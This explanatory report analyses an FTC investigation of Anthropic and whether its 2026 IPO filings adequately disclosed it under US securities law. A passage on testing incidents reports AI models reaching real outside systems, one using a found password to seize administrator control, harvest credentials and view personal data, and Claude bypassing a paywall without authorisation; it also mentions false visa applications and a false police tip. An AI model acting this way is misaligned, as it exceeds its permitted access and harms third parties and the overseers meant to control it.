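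The FTC has also made companies delete AI models. In 2021, Everalbum, a photo-storage company, had to delete models built with its users' photos. Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, accepted a similar condition in 2023, along with a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance. In both cases the FTC objected to how the company had collected or used people's images. It has not published a comparable claim about how Anthropic trained Claude, so an order to delete Claude is unlikely. The FTC could more easily justify ordering Anthropic to delete any outsiders' data that the models copied during testing, and it might extend that order to a model trained on the data.

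FTC orders can also bind executives. In a 2022 settlement over a data breach at Drizly, an alcohol delivery company, the FTC imposed security duties on the chief executive that would also apply at his future employers. Anthropic's executives therefore have a personal reason to take their testimony seriously.

**Administrative complaint.** If settlement talks fail, the commissioners can vote to issue a complaint, which goes to an administrative law judge at the FTC. Either side can appeal the judge's decision to the commissioners, and the company can then appeal to a federal court of appeals. The FTC can order the company to stop the conduct and take related steps, but it cannot award refunds or penalties at this stage.

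Any order must be specific. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order that told LabMD, a medical laboratory, to maintain a reasonable data-security programme, because the order did not spell out what the company had to do. The FTC could also find it difficult to write a specific order on AI testing, because technical standards are still changing.

**Federal lawsuit.** The FTC can go straight to a federal court for an injunction if it believes a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. Anthropic told the Super Intelligence Force that the activity involving government systems had stopped, according to Curi and colleagues, and it could argue that a court has nothing left to prohibit. A federal appeals court in Philadelphia accepted a similar argument in 2019, though its rulings do not bind courts in California. A claim about Anthropic's current marketing would avoid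 this problem. The FTC could seek refunds or penalties in the same lawsuit only if it also sued under a law that provides for them.

### How long it could take

FTC investigations of large companies often last more than a year before anything public happens. The table shows the time from the start of each investigation, or the first public report of it, to a settlement or lawsuit.

| Investigation | Start or first report | First public outcome | Time |
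| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook, privacy | March 2018 | Settlement, July 2019 | 16 months |
| Equifax, data breach | September 2017 | Settlement, July 2019 | 22 months |
| Amazon, Prime subscriptions | March 2021 | Lawsuit, June 2023 | 27 months |
| OpenAI, earlier inquiry into ChatGPT | July 2023 | None publicly known | |

A contested case takes much longer. Amazon settled in September 2025, 27 months after the FTC sued, for $2.5 billion in penalties and refunds. It paid so much because the FTC had sued under the subscription statute as well as Section 5. The FTC's administrative case against Intuit over advertisements for "free" tax software took 22 months from complaint to final order, and Intuit then appealed.

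CBS News dates the start of the current investigation to the summer of 2026. If it takes as long as the Facebook, Equifax or Amazon investigations did, the first public outcome will come between late 2027 and late 2028. Those cases were unusually prominent, so the range is only a rough guide. The FTC could move faster if it found a clear false statement in the documents, since Ferguson has said he will sue without waiting for full answers when the FTC already has the evidence. But an investigation that began in the summer would normally still have been open when Anthropic's shares were listed in November.

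## What securities law requires a company to disclose about an open investigation

No rule of US securities law expressly requires a company to tell investors that the government is investigating it. Whether Anthropic had to disclose the FTC investigation in its registration statement depended on four SEC rules and an accounting standard, each with its own test.

The SEC rules all involve materiality. Under the Supreme Court's test, which Judge Koeltl applied in *In re Lions Gate Entertainment Corp. Securities Litigation* (2016), a fact is material if it would probably have significantly changed the "total mix" of information for a reasonable investor. For something that may never happen, such as an FTC lawsuit, courts weigh both how likely it is and how much it would matter, so an unlikely event can be material if it would be serious enough.

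Lions Gate, a film company, had paid the SEC a $7.5 million penalty, less than 1% of one quarter's revenue, and Koeltl found it immaterial. Federal courts in New York treat 5% of the relevant figure as a rough starting point for materiality. By that measure, an FTC payment would have to reach about $850 million to be material against Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion. But courts also consider factors other than the size of a payment. Koeltl noted that the penalty had not endangered an important line of business, whereas an FTC order restricting how Anthropic tests or sells Claude might. *Disclosing a Government Investigation During a Securities Offering* (2020), a guide by the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, also lists whether the investigation involves senior management.

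### Is an investigation a "legal proceeding"?

Item 103 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's list of what companies must disclose outside their financial statements, covers legal proceedings. According to the text on FindLaw, a company must briefly describe any material pending proceeding other than routine litigation, and any proceeding "known to be contemplated by governmental authorities". It can leave out a claim mainly for damages if the amount is no more than 10% of its current assets.

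Lawyers disagree about when an investigation becomes a "contemplated" proceeding. One could argue that an agency is already contemplating a case once it has issued compulsory demands for documents and testimony, especially at the FTC, where each demand must identify a possible violation. The word "contemplated" must also cover something short of a filed lawsuit, because "pending" already covers filed lawsuits.

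Courts have mostly rejected that argument. In *Richman v. Goldman Sachs* (2012), investors complained that the bank had not disclosed a Wells notice, a letter in which SEC staff tell a company that they intend to recommend charges. The judge found that the government was not known to be contemplating a proceeding, because the staff had only been considering a recommendation and the SEC had taken no action (Reed Smith, 2012). In a 2013 case against the insurer MetLife, another New York judge held that Item 103 did not cover an investigation by more than thirty states.

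Koeltl reached the same result in *Lions Gate*, where the SEC had issued subpoenas and several Wells notices. He pointed out that Item 103 requires a company to state the court or agency, the date the case began, the parties, the alleged facts and the relief sought. A company cannot supply those details before anyone has brought a case. Early disclosure would also have publicised fraud allegations that the SEC later dropped.

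On this reasoning, Item 103 probably did not cover the FTC investigation in November 2026. Only the FTC's commissioners can authorise a complaint, and nothing public suggests that staff had recommended one. The investigation was therefore at an earlier stage than those in *Richman* and *Lions Gate*. However, these are New York trial-court rulings, which judges elsewhere do not have to follow. They also leave room for an earlier duty to disclose. Hunton Andrews Kurth reads *Richman* as requiring disclosure once litigation is "substantially certain to occur".

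### Risk factors, known uncertainties and missing context

Item 105 requires a company to discuss the material factors that make its shares a speculative or risky investment. An investigation can be one of these factors even if it is not a legal proceeding. Judge Koeltl rejected a claim under an earlier version of the rule, which covered only the "most significant" factors. The SEC changed this to "material" in 2020, so a company now has a weaker argument for omitting an investigation that is important but not among its greatest risks. The SEC also discourages generic warnings that could apply to any company.

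Item 303 governs management's discussion of the company's finances. It requires the company to disclose trends and uncertainties known to management that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on its results or access to cash. "Reasonably likely" is a lower standard than "more likely than not" but a higher one than "remote".

Koeltl doubted that an investigation of a single past transaction could be an uncertainty of this kind. An investigation of a company's main product is a closer case, because a ban on certain features or marketing claims could reduce future sales. But management would need some basis for thinking that outcome reasonably likely, and it is hard to have one a few weeks after the first demand.

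SEC Rule 408 requires a registration statement to include, beyond what the specific disclosure items call for, any material information needed to keep the required statements from misleading investors. If a company describes its safety testing as a competitive strength while knowing that a regulator is investigating that testing, the description could mislead investors unless the company discloses the investigation, even if no specific item requires it.

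### The accounting standard for possible losses

The financial statements have a separate test. Accounting Standards Codification 450-20 (ASC 450-20), part of the US accounting rules, sorts possible losses by likelihood:

- **Probable.** The company records the loss as an expense if it can reasonably estimate the amount.
- **Reasonably possible.** This means more than remote but less than likely. The company describes the possible loss in the notes to its accounts and gives an estimate, or explains that it cannot make one.
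- **Remote.** The company generally does not have to disclose anything.

Facebook's earlier FTC case shows how an investigation can move up this scale. In April 2019, three months before it settled, Facebook recorded a $3 billion expense and told investors that the loss could reach $5 billion, the amount it eventually paid.

When nobody has yet made a claim, the company must first consider whether anyone is likely to. In *Lions Gate*, Koeltl held that the SEC investigation was neither pending nor threatened litigation under the standard. The SEC has sometimes taken a stricter view. It sued the drug company Mylan for failing to disclose or record a possible loss while the Justice Department investigated whether Mylan had underpaid rebates on its EpiPen allergy injector. Mylan agreed in 2019 to pay $30 million. That investigation concerned a sum that Mylan could try to calculate. The FTC had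 made no public demand for money from Anthropic, so recording an expense in November would have been premature on the known facts.

### Changes to the rules in 2025 and 2026

These tests appear to have stayed the same from the start of 2025 until Anthropic sold its shares, though the SEC was considering broad changes. The agency invited comments on all of Regulation S-K until 13 April 2026, according to Mondaq's *SEC Releases Statement on Reforming Regulation S-K Disclosure Requirements*. On 19 May it proposed making registered offerings easier and extending lighter disclosure requirements to most public companies, according to Baker McKenzie's *SEC Proposes Significant Public Offering Reforms* (2026). On 13 November it also proposed changes concerning executive and director pay. As of early December 2026, there were no prominent reports that the SEC had amended Items 103, 105 or 303.

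In September 2025 the SEC announced that it would no longer hold up an offering because a company required investors to arbitrate their claims. That policy took effect and could affect where investors bring a claim, but it does not change what a company must disclose.

### Half-truths about an investigation

Even when a company can lawfully say nothing about an investigation, it can break the law by giving an incomplete account of it. The closest precedent for Anthropic involves the same kind of order that the FTC sent, but issued by the Justice Department under a different statute.

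In October 2012, the US government served a civil investigative demand on BioScrip, a healthcare company, as part of an investigation into alleged kickbacks for promoting a drug. In its annual report five months later, BioScrip wrote that there could be "no assurance that we will not receive subpoenas" or requests for documents. It also said it believed it was in substantial compliance with the law. The company sold shares in April 2013, and a large stockholder sold more in August. BioScrip disclosed the demand on 23 September. Its shares fell about 6% that day and about 18% the next.

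Judge Nathan (2015), in *In re Bioscrip, Inc. Securities Litigation*, allowed the investors' claims about the demand to go ahead. She agreed that no rule they had identified independently required BioScrip to disclose it. But a reasonable investor could have taken the company's warning about future subpoenas to mean that it was not already answering one. The statement about legal compliance made that impression worse, because BioScrip knew from the demand what conduct the government was investigating.

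Nathan was ruling on whether the case could proceed, so she had to assume that the investors' allegations were true. BioScrip had a substantial defense, because the government did not tell the company until September 2013 that it was considering civil claims. No court finally decided the issue because BioScrip settled for $10.9 million, according to Bernstein Litowitz's *In re BioScrip, Inc. Securities Litigation*.

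In *Noto v. 22nd Century Group* (2022), a federal appeals court in New York applied similar reasoning to a company with weaknesses in its accounting. Proskauer's *Second Circuit Reverses Dismissal of Securities Claim* (2022) identifies three facts behind the decision: the company had disclosed the weaknesses, it had said it was working on them and later that it had fixed them, and the SEC was investigating those same weaknesses throughout. Because it had made those statements, the company also had to disclose the investigation.

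Lions Gate won because it had said much less. In its reports, the company mentioned unspecified "claims and legal proceedings" and gave its opinion, which proved correct, that none would have a material effect. Judge Koeltl found that the company had made no statement about the investigated transactions during the relevant period that could have been misleading without disclosure of the investigation.

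Anthropic's position was closer to 22nd Century's than to Lions Gate's, because it had published detailed accounts of the testing incidents and its efforts to prevent more. If its prospectus had repeated those assurances without mentioning that the FTC was investigating security incidents and safeguards, investors would have had a plausible complaint under *Noto*, whether or not Item 103 applied. Anthropic reduced that risk by mentioning the investigation in its S-1.

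### Risks that have already happened

Companies usually write risk factors with words such as "may" and "could". When the event has already occurred, that wording can mislead investors into thinking it is only a possibility.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and neighbouring states, has applied this principle to technology companies. In 2018 Google discovered a software flaw that had exposed private data from its social network, Google+. Google's parent company, Alphabet, then told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. The court ruled in 2021 that investors could sue over that statement, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

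The same court went further in a 2023 case against Facebook. The company had warned that improper access to user data could harm its business, although it already knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused such data. Facebook argued that the misuse had not yet harmed its business and that a risk factor is a warning about the future. The court held that the warning could still be misleading because Facebook had presented the misuse itself as hypothetical. The Supreme Court heard argument in the case but dismissed it in November 2024 without ruling on it.

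Other courts have been more sympathetic to companies. In a 2015 case against the restaurant group Yum! Brands, the Sixth Circuit reasoned that investors do not read risk factors as reports on a company's current condition. Facebook's argument therefore still has some judicial support, but Anthropic is based in San Francisco, where the Ninth Circuit's rulings bind federal trial courts.

SEC enforcement is another reason for caution. In the EpiPen case, the SEC also objected to Mylan's warning that the government might disagree with how it classified its products for rebates, because a federal agency had already told Mylan that EpiPen was misclassified.

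The principle applies only to the part of a risk that has come true. Once the FTC had sent its demands, Anthropic could not safely write that regulators "may" investigate it, but it could still write that the investigation "may" lead to a penalty or a change in its products, because neither had happened.

### Why the duty continues until the sale

A registration statement must be accurate both when the company files it and when it becomes effective, so Anthropic had to add any material information about the testimony demands by 18 November, even if the demands arrived after it had filed its S-1.

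Section 12(a)(2) of the Securities Act also lets buyers recover from the seller if the prospectus was misleading. Liability depends on what the seller had told them by the time they agreed to buy, so a company cannot cure an omission by sending a correction afterward.

Hunton Andrews Kurth advises companies to check for developments before the roadshow or other launch, before pricing, and before settlement, when investors pay and receive their shares. Bad news between pricing and settlement can give investors a right to cancel and can force the company to set a new price. For Anthropic that period was 18 to 20 November. The firm also advises postponing an offering if an investigation is likely to make the existing disclosure inadequate before the sale is complete.

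### Section 11: who can sue and who can be liable

Section 11 of the Securities Act lets investors sue if a registration statement contained an untrue statement of material fact when it took effect. They can also sue if it omitted a material fact that the company was required to state or that was needed to keep the rest from being misleading. Investors do not have to prove that anyone intended to deceive them.

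Anyone who acquired shares issued under the registration statement can sue, including someone who bought them later on the exchange. The buyer must trace the shares to that registration statement, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Slack Technologies v. Pirani* (2023). Tracing is usually easy just after an IPO, because most insiders have agreed not to sell. It becomes much harder once their unregistered shares mix with the registered ones.

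A buyer who knew about the omission at the time of purchase cannot recover. The FTC had publicly confirmed its investigation seven weeks before the sale, so an investor could hardly claim that Anthropic had hidden the investigation's existence. A claim about undisclosed details would be more plausible, for instance if a demand had identified a specific violation that contradicted something in the prospectus.

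Investors can sue the company, its directors, the underwriters and the executives who signed the registration statement. They can also sue experts such as auditors, but only over the parts those experts prepared or certified. The company is liable for a material error even if it took every reasonable precaution.

The other defendants can escape liability through the due-diligence defence by showing that they investigated reasonably and reasonably believed the registration statement was accurate when it took effect. For parts certified by an expert, defendants other than that expert need only show that they had no reasonable ground to doubt them. In *Escott v. BarChris* (1968), a judge rejected the underwriters' defence because they had relied on management's answers without checking them against the company's records.

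An underwriter's lawyers would want to see the FTC's demands, not just a summary. If an executive had already testified, the lawyers would also want to know what the FTC had asked, although the company might not have a transcript.

Investors must sue within a year of when they discovered the problem or should have discovered it, and no later than three years after the shares were first offered to the public. For Anthropic's offering, the final deadline falls in November 2029.

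### How Section 11 damages work

To calculate damages, the court starts with what the buyer paid, up to the offering price, and subtracts the share's value when the suit began. If the buyer sold before then, the court subtracts the sale price instead. If the buyer sells during the lawsuit, the court uses the sale price only if it makes the damages smaller.

Suppose investors sue Anthropic over an omission when its shares are worth $75. The figures below are invented, except for the $83 offering price and the $97.17 first-day close.

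| Buyer | Calculation | Maximum damages per share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paid $83 and still holds the share | $83 − $75 | $8 |
| Paid $97.17 on the exchange and still holds the share | $83 − $75 | $8 |
| Paid $83 and sold at $79 before the suit | $83 − $79 | $4 |
| Paid $83 and sold at $80 during the suit | $83 − $80 | $3 |
| Paid $83 and sold at $70 during the suit | $83 − $75 | $8 |

The defendants can reduce these amounts by proving that something other than the omission caused part of the fall. If they showed that a general decline in technology shares accounted for $5 of the $8, the first buyer would receive $3. The defendants bear the burden of proof, so the buyer benefits if nobody can separate the causes.

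If all 1.127 billion shares from the offering qualified for the full $8, the claim would be worth about $9 billion. Real claims are usually much smaller because some buyers sell early and the parties tend to settle. A buyer has no damages while the shares are worth at least $83, unless the buyer has already sold for less.

### Didi's listing in 2021

Shareholders sued Didi, the Chinese ride-hailing company, when regulatory trouble emerged immediately after its IPO. Didi listed in New York on 30 June 2021, raising $4.4 billion. Within days, China's cyberspace regulator announced a review of the company and ordered app stores to remove its main app. Didi lost about $15 billion in market value on 6 July alone, and investors filed the first two suits that evening, according to *Didi's problems with Chinese regulators lead to two U.S. shareholder suits* (Dolmetsch, 2021).

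Those first suits accused Didi of failing to disclose talks with Chinese authorities. Investors in the later combined case made the more serious claim that the government had ordered Didi to postpone the IPO until it resolved cybersecurity and privacy concerns, and that Didi had concealed the order and gone ahead, as The Standard's *DiDi Global's US$740 million IPO settlement likely ready next month* reports. Didi's prospectus had mentioned regulatory scrutiny in general terms, so the dispute was largely about whether it had withheld the most important fact.

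China fined Didi about $1.2 billion in July 2022, a month after its shares left the New York Stock Exchange. In August 2025 Didi agreed to pay investors $740 million while denying their claims (Liao and Lu, 2025, *Chinese Ride-Hailer Didi Agrees to Pay USD740 Million*). The settlement was worth about a sixth of the money Didi had raised. A federal judge in New York gave it final approval on 16 June 2026, almost five years after the listing. It covers shares bought from 30 June to 21 July 2021, according to Kessler Topaz's *DiDi Global Inc. Securities Fraud Class Action*.

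The settlement does not establish that Didi broke the law, but it shows how expensive such a claim can be. Anthropic's situation differed in important ways. The FTC had announced its investigation before Anthropic's public filing, and nobody has reported that the agency told the company to delay its IPO. The FTC also could not have stopped sales of Claude within days on its own authority, as the Chinese regulator did with Didi's app.

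### What changes after listing

A listed company must file an annual report on Form 10-K, which includes legal proceedings and risk factors, and quarterly reports on Form 10-Q, which update both. Anthropic's November amendment contained third-quarter results, so its first regular report will probably be the annual report for 2026, due by the end of March 2027.

Companies must report certain events on Form 8-K, usually within four business days, but receiving an investigative demand is not one of them, so a company can often wait until its next regular report to disclose a new demand. It may have to disclose it sooner if it wants to sell more shares or if the demand makes statements it is still making to investors misleading. Executives who know material information that the public does not must not trade the company's securities.

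On 5 May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies report every six months instead of every quarter (SRFC, 2026). The new half-yearly form would still cover legal proceedings and material changes to risk factors, according to Cahill's *SEC Proposed Rules Would Overhaul Public Company Reporting*. The plan was still only a proposal on 24 November, when Knowledge at Wharton published a group of professors' criticism of it in *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026).

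Investors who sue over these later reports mainly rely on Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general ban on securities fraud, which also applies to statements made during an IPO. They must prove that the defendant knew or recklessly disregarded that a statement was misleading, that they relied on the statement, and that it caused their loss. But they do not have to trace their shares to a registration statement, and the offering price does not cap their damages. Someone who paid $97.17 could seek compensation for a fall from that price.

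In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that investors cannot use Rule 10b-5's ban on misleading statements to sue a company over pure silence, even if Item 303 required disclosure. The omission must have made something the company said misleading. Section 11 has no such limit, because it expressly covers required facts that a company left out. The SEC can still take action against a listed company that omits a required disclosure.

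Once a company is listed, a legal safe harbour protects many of its forecasts and other forward-looking statements from private lawsuits if meaningful warnings accompany them. The safe harbour does not cover statements made in an IPO, including those in Anthropic's prospectus, but it may cover the company's later predictions about how the FTC investigation will affect its business. It would not protect a statement about the present, such as a claim that the company has received no further demands.

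## What Anthropic's filings told investors about the FTC

Anthropic disclosed the FTC's October document demand in its S-1 of 26 October. The FTC sent its demands for testimony the same day. As of early December 2026, no prominent report had established whether a later version of the filing mentions them.

The usual places to disclose an investigation in a registration statement are the risk factors, the legal proceedings section, management's discussion of the company's finances, and the notes to the accounts. Each has its own legal test for disclosure, so a company can properly mention an investigation in one and leave it out of another.

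### The draft that Reuters saw

Reuters reviewed a confidential draft of the prospectus about a month before the public filing. *Anthropic's leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth* (Nolan, 2026) cites a 28 September Reuters report on the draft. The FTC confirmed its investigation two days after that report.

Reuters probably saw a later revision of the 1 June draft. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), a Reuters report of 2 October, says the draft discussed export restrictions that the Commerce Department imposed in June on two Claude models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department lifted them on 30 June, according to FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026). If the draft also mentioned that the restrictions had been lifted, as the Reuters report suggests,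 Anthropic wrote the passage on 30 June or later.

The draft cannot have described the October demands, because the FTC had not sent them yet, but it could have mentioned earlier contact with the agency. The Reuters report of 2 October lists several government actions from the draft and does not mention the FTC. This is weak evidence that the draft did not mention it either, because the report is short and selective. Still, Reuters had good reason to look for any mention of the FTC, which had confirmed the investigation two days earlier.

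Anthropic also described the government's export restrictions in the draft. It named the department and the month, and told investors that it had switched off both models for every customer to comply. It warned that similar actions could follow and could cause "significant reputational harm" whatever the outcome.

### The document demand in the S-1

*Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) gives the fullest press account of the FTC passage. Anthropic disclosed that the FTC had sent it a civil investigative demand in October, seeking material on consumer protection, privacy, data protection, and product safety and security. Curi reported on the day of the filing that the company warned the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

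Until then, the public knew the subjects of the demand only from Curi's anonymous source, who had listed security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. The two lists are consistent, since Anthropic named broader subjects that would cover the kinds of documents the source named. Anthropic's list is more authoritative because the company is liable to investors for false statements in its S-1, but the phrase "product safety and security" leaves out the source's detail that the FTC was asking about particular incidents.

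The warning about model design was more informative to investors than the warning about costs, because almost any investigation of a large company can be expensive. A change in how Claude works could affect what customers will pay for, and it could last 20 years, a common term for an FTC consent order.

Almazora discusses the demand together with Anthropic's warnings about lawsuits. The company told investors that it could face claims for product liability, negligence, breaches of consumer protection law and failure to warn. These could arise from what its models produce, what its AI agents do on their own, or how customers use them. It added that the law has not settled whether an AI system is a product or a service. The answer could affect how much Anthropic has to pay, because US courts can hold the maker of a defective product liable even if it took reasonable care.

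That placement suggests the FTC passage is in the risk factors. It is unclear from press reports whether Anthropic also described the demand under legal proceedings or in the notes to its financial statements.

Anthropic published its S-1 the same day as the testimony demands, so it probably could not have described them without advance notice from the FTC. It could have warned that the FTC might question its executives, because Curi and others had already reported that plan. No prominent report says whether the S-1 contains such a warning.

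### The testing incidents and the training pause

Anthropic also described its testing failures in the S-1. Four models had reached real computer systems during tests, in sessions that lasted 10 to 34 hours, according to Almazora.

In one case, an early version of a model kept working on an impossible task. It found a stored password and used it to take administrator control of another organisation's system. It then collected more passwords and other credentials, changed system settings and viewed one person's personal data.

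These four failures appear to be the ones Anthropic had already made public, although Almazora calls them previously undisclosed. Only some details seem to be new, perhaps including the length of the sessions. The bigger change is legal, since investors can sue under Section 11 over a false statement in a registration statement but not over one in a blog post.

Anthropic told investors that it had notified everyone affected. It also said it had found no evidence that the models had tried to evade human oversight or coordinate with one another. The FTC can check both statements against the records it has demanded. If the records contradicted either statement, both investors and the FTC might have a claim against Anthropic.

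The company separately disclosed that it had waited more than a month before starting to pre-train its next frontier base model. Pre-training is the long first stage of building a model, when it learns from very large amounts of data. According to the prospectus, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month*, training a frontier model takes weeks or months.

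Anthropic attributed this delay to the need to protect against theft, especially theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), rather than to the incidents or the FTC. The pauses in testing and training that followed the incidents were separate from this delay.

The month-long delay is still relevant to the FTC passage. Anthropic warned that similar pauses could postpone revenue and let competitors pull ahead, and an FTC order that required new controls on testing could have the same effect. The delay therefore gives investors a rough idea of what a change in the company's methods might cost, though it is not an estimate of the investigation's cost.

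Anthropic disclosed another incident on 25 October, the day before it published the S-1. Claude had got around a paywall and collected publicly available voter totals for Georgia without human authorisation. The company would have had little time to add this to the S-1 but could have included it in an amendment.

### The length and arrangement of the risk factors

CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* counts 93 pages of risk factors in a 335-page filing, about 28%. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counts about 94 pages out of roughly 300, and Reuters also counts about 94. The risk factors section begins on page 26, so it ends at about page 118 or 119.

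Reuters found that the section was longer than in the draft it had reviewed. Anthropic must have added a description of the October document demand between the two versions, but a passage on one investigation could explain only a small part of the added length.

SEC rules require a company to arrange its risk factors logically under headings, with generic risks at the end. If the section exceeds 15 pages, the company must also summarise the main risks in no more than two pages near the front of the prospectus. Many investors will read only that summary, so whether it mentions the FTC matters more than whether the full section has 93 or 94 pages. It is unclear from press accounts whether the summary mentions the FTC.

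Some coverage of the filing emphasised more striking material than the FTC passage. Nolan's headline mentioned human extinction, the company's dispute with the Pentagon and the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* emphasised existential risk and voting shareholders' limited power to replace directors and managers. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, led with the warning that the company's views on safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action".

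### The amendments and the final prospectus

Anthropic had several chances to update the FTC passage before it sold any shares. The table shows what is known about each version from press reports and the filings' covers.

| Version | Date (2026) | The FTC | Other contents or changes | Risk factors begin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidential draft seen by Reuters | By 28 September | Predates the October demands | Warnings about the Pentagon and the Commerce Department | Unknown |
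| S-1 | 26 October | Describes the document demand and its possible effects | Testing incidents; training delay | Page 26 |
| Amendment No. 1 | 2 November | Unclear whether it mentions the testimony demands | Third-quarter accounts; new wording on AI progress | Page 27 |
| Amendment No. 2 | 10 November | Unclear | Price range and number of shares | Page 29 |
| Amendment No. 3 | 17 November | Unclear | Nasdaq's approval of the listing | Unknown |
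| Final prospectus | Price set on 18 November | Unclear | Final price and number of shares | Unknown |

Companies usually amend a filing to answer comments from SEC staff or to update their accounts. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, classifies the first amendment to Anthropic's filing as an update. Anthropic replaced its half-year accounts with accounts for the nine months to 30 September and rewrote the discussion of its finances.

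Anthropic also added to its risk factors that, by its own estimates, it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework. The threshold is for AI that dramatically speeds up progress in AI. Anthropic was therefore revising its risk factors in the week after the FTC sent the testimony demands, and it could easily have added a sentence about the demands.

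The notes to the new accounts may also mention the FTC's demands. Anthropic stated that it had reviewed events after 30 September through 2 November, a period that includes both rounds of demands. Under US accounting rules, a company must disclose an event from such a period if leaving it out would make the accounts misleading. Management therefore had to consider whether the demands met that test, but it could have decided that they did not and left them out of the notes.

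Anthropic probably knew more about what the FTC wanted from its executives by the time it filed the second amendment on 10 November. The standard deadline for meeting FTC staff about the testimony was the day before.

The final prospectus mainly adds the price and the terms that depend on it. A company normally makes other important changes before the SEC declares the registration statement effective, so Amendment No. 3 was the last ordinary opportunity to make them. A company can also give investors new facts in a separate written notice filed with the SEC.

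The start of the risk factors moved from page 26 to page 27 and then to page 29, so Anthropic had lengthened the material before them. The page numbers don't show whether or how it changed the FTC passage.

The lack of news coverage is poor evidence that Anthropic left the testimony demands out of the amendments, because reporters had more prominent subjects to cover, first the quarterly loss and then the share price. Anyone can settle the question by reading the amendments on EDGAR, the SEC's public database, under registration number 333-299633. A mention could be as short as one clause in any of the four places where a company can describe an investigation.

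### The wording and the legal tests

Anthropic told investors about the FTC's document demand, although Item 103, the rule on legal proceedings, probably did not require it to disclose the investigation.

The passage is also strong under Item 105, which covers risk factors. Anthropic named the agency, the type of demand, the month and the subjects, and it connected the investigation to the design of its product. A warning only that regulators sometimes investigate technology companies would have been much weaker.

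Anthropic also wrote in the passage that it had received a demand, rather than presenting one as a possibility. It used "could" for the costs and design changes, which was accurate because the FTC had not imposed any. The company was presumably already paying lawyers to answer the demand, but their fees would be trivial compared with its revenue.

Some of Anthropic's wording about its models looks riskier. Nolan quotes a warning that misaligned behaviour in internal use could "result in models operating outside of our intended controls", although models had already escaped the company's controls during tests. The Ninth Circuit objected to this kind of hypothetical wording in the Facebook case. But Anthropic described the testing escapes in the same document, so a reader of the whole filing would know that the danger was real. To be complete, the filing would also need to cover the false visa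 applications and the false police tip, which the company had disclosed on 9 October.

Anthropic also did much to avoid a half-truth under Rule 408. It reassured investors about the testing incidents in the S-1, but it told them in the same document that the FTC was investigating product safety and security.

The later versions are harder to judge. If the S-1 warned that Anthropic "may receive" further demands and the company left those words unchanged on 18 November, the warning would have the same flaw as BioScrip's, because the FTC had sent more demands by then. If Anthropic wrote only that it had received a document demand, leaving out the testimony demands would be easier to defend. No press account quotes the passage fully enough to show which wording the company used.

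Item 303 and the accounting standard probably required little more disclosure at such an early stage of the investigation. The accounts in the S-1 ended on 30 June, more than three months before the first demand, so the most natural place for any mention would have been a note about later events.

### Whether the disclosure was adequate

No prominent lawyer, investor or regulator appears to have publicly called the FTC passage inadequate or defended it in detail. The closest thing to a general critique is a close reading of the filing by Mowshowitz, a writer on AI. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that Anthropic played down the danger of its technology and how far it would go to pay for safety. That criticism concerns Anthropic's account of AI risk, not the FTC.

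Mowshowitz also answers a complaint that Anthropic was hiding its third-quarter results by leaving them out of the S-1. The company had only 26 days after the quarter ended, which Mowshowitz considers too little time to prepare full results to the standard of an S-1. Mowshowitz expected the results in the next amendment, and Anthropic included them there. The same reasoning excuses leaving out of the S-1 the testimony demands that arrived the day it was filed, but it would not excuse still omitting them from a registration statement three weeks later.

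Press accounts of the passage mention no estimate of Anthropic's potential loss. A figure in October would have been close to a guess, because the FTC had not accused the company of anything and generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5 alone. Anthropic could have explained those limits and described the usual terms of a consent order, which would have helped investors more than an estimate.

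Critics could also argue that the passage is easy to miss among more than 90 pages of risks. Mowshowitz describes S-1s as mostly repetitive boilerplate that nobody will read, but adds that "the parts that count still count". Some US courts accept a similar argument, the buried facts doctrine, which holds that a company has not properly disclosed a fact if it presents it in a way that conceals it. Concealment would be hard to show here, because Curi had found the warning and reported it by 2 p.m. on the day of the filing, and Almazora mentioned the investigation in the first sentence of an article two days later. Ordinary investors are less likely than reporters to search a filing for the FTC, but they could read about the investigation in the news.

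Based on its reported wording, the S-1 passage was probably adequate on 26 October. It described specifically what had happened and did not present any outcome of the investigation as certain.

The testimony demands are the more serious issue. They showed that the FTC wanted to question the company's leaders as well as obtain documents, which made the investigation more likely to be material. Anthropic also had little reason to keep the demands secret, since an FTC spokesperson had already confirmed them. The cautious course was to disclose them in the first amendment to its filing.

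If Anthropic left the demands out of its filings, investors still would not necessarily have a strong claim. They would have to show that the demands were material even though the S-1 had already disclosed the investigation and the press had reported the demands more than three weeks before the sale.

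## Whether Anthropic was singled out

Anthropic warned in its S-1 that its positions on AI regulation and safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Stanciuc, drawing on passages quoted by Politico and Axios, reports that the company listed investigations, selective use of rules, and worse treatment in government contracts and staff visas as possible consequences. The company also said it could face enforcement that similar competitors might not. Anthropic did not name President Trump, but Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026) quotes Axios as saying "the subtext is clear". Anthropic told investors that it expected to continue its political advocacy.

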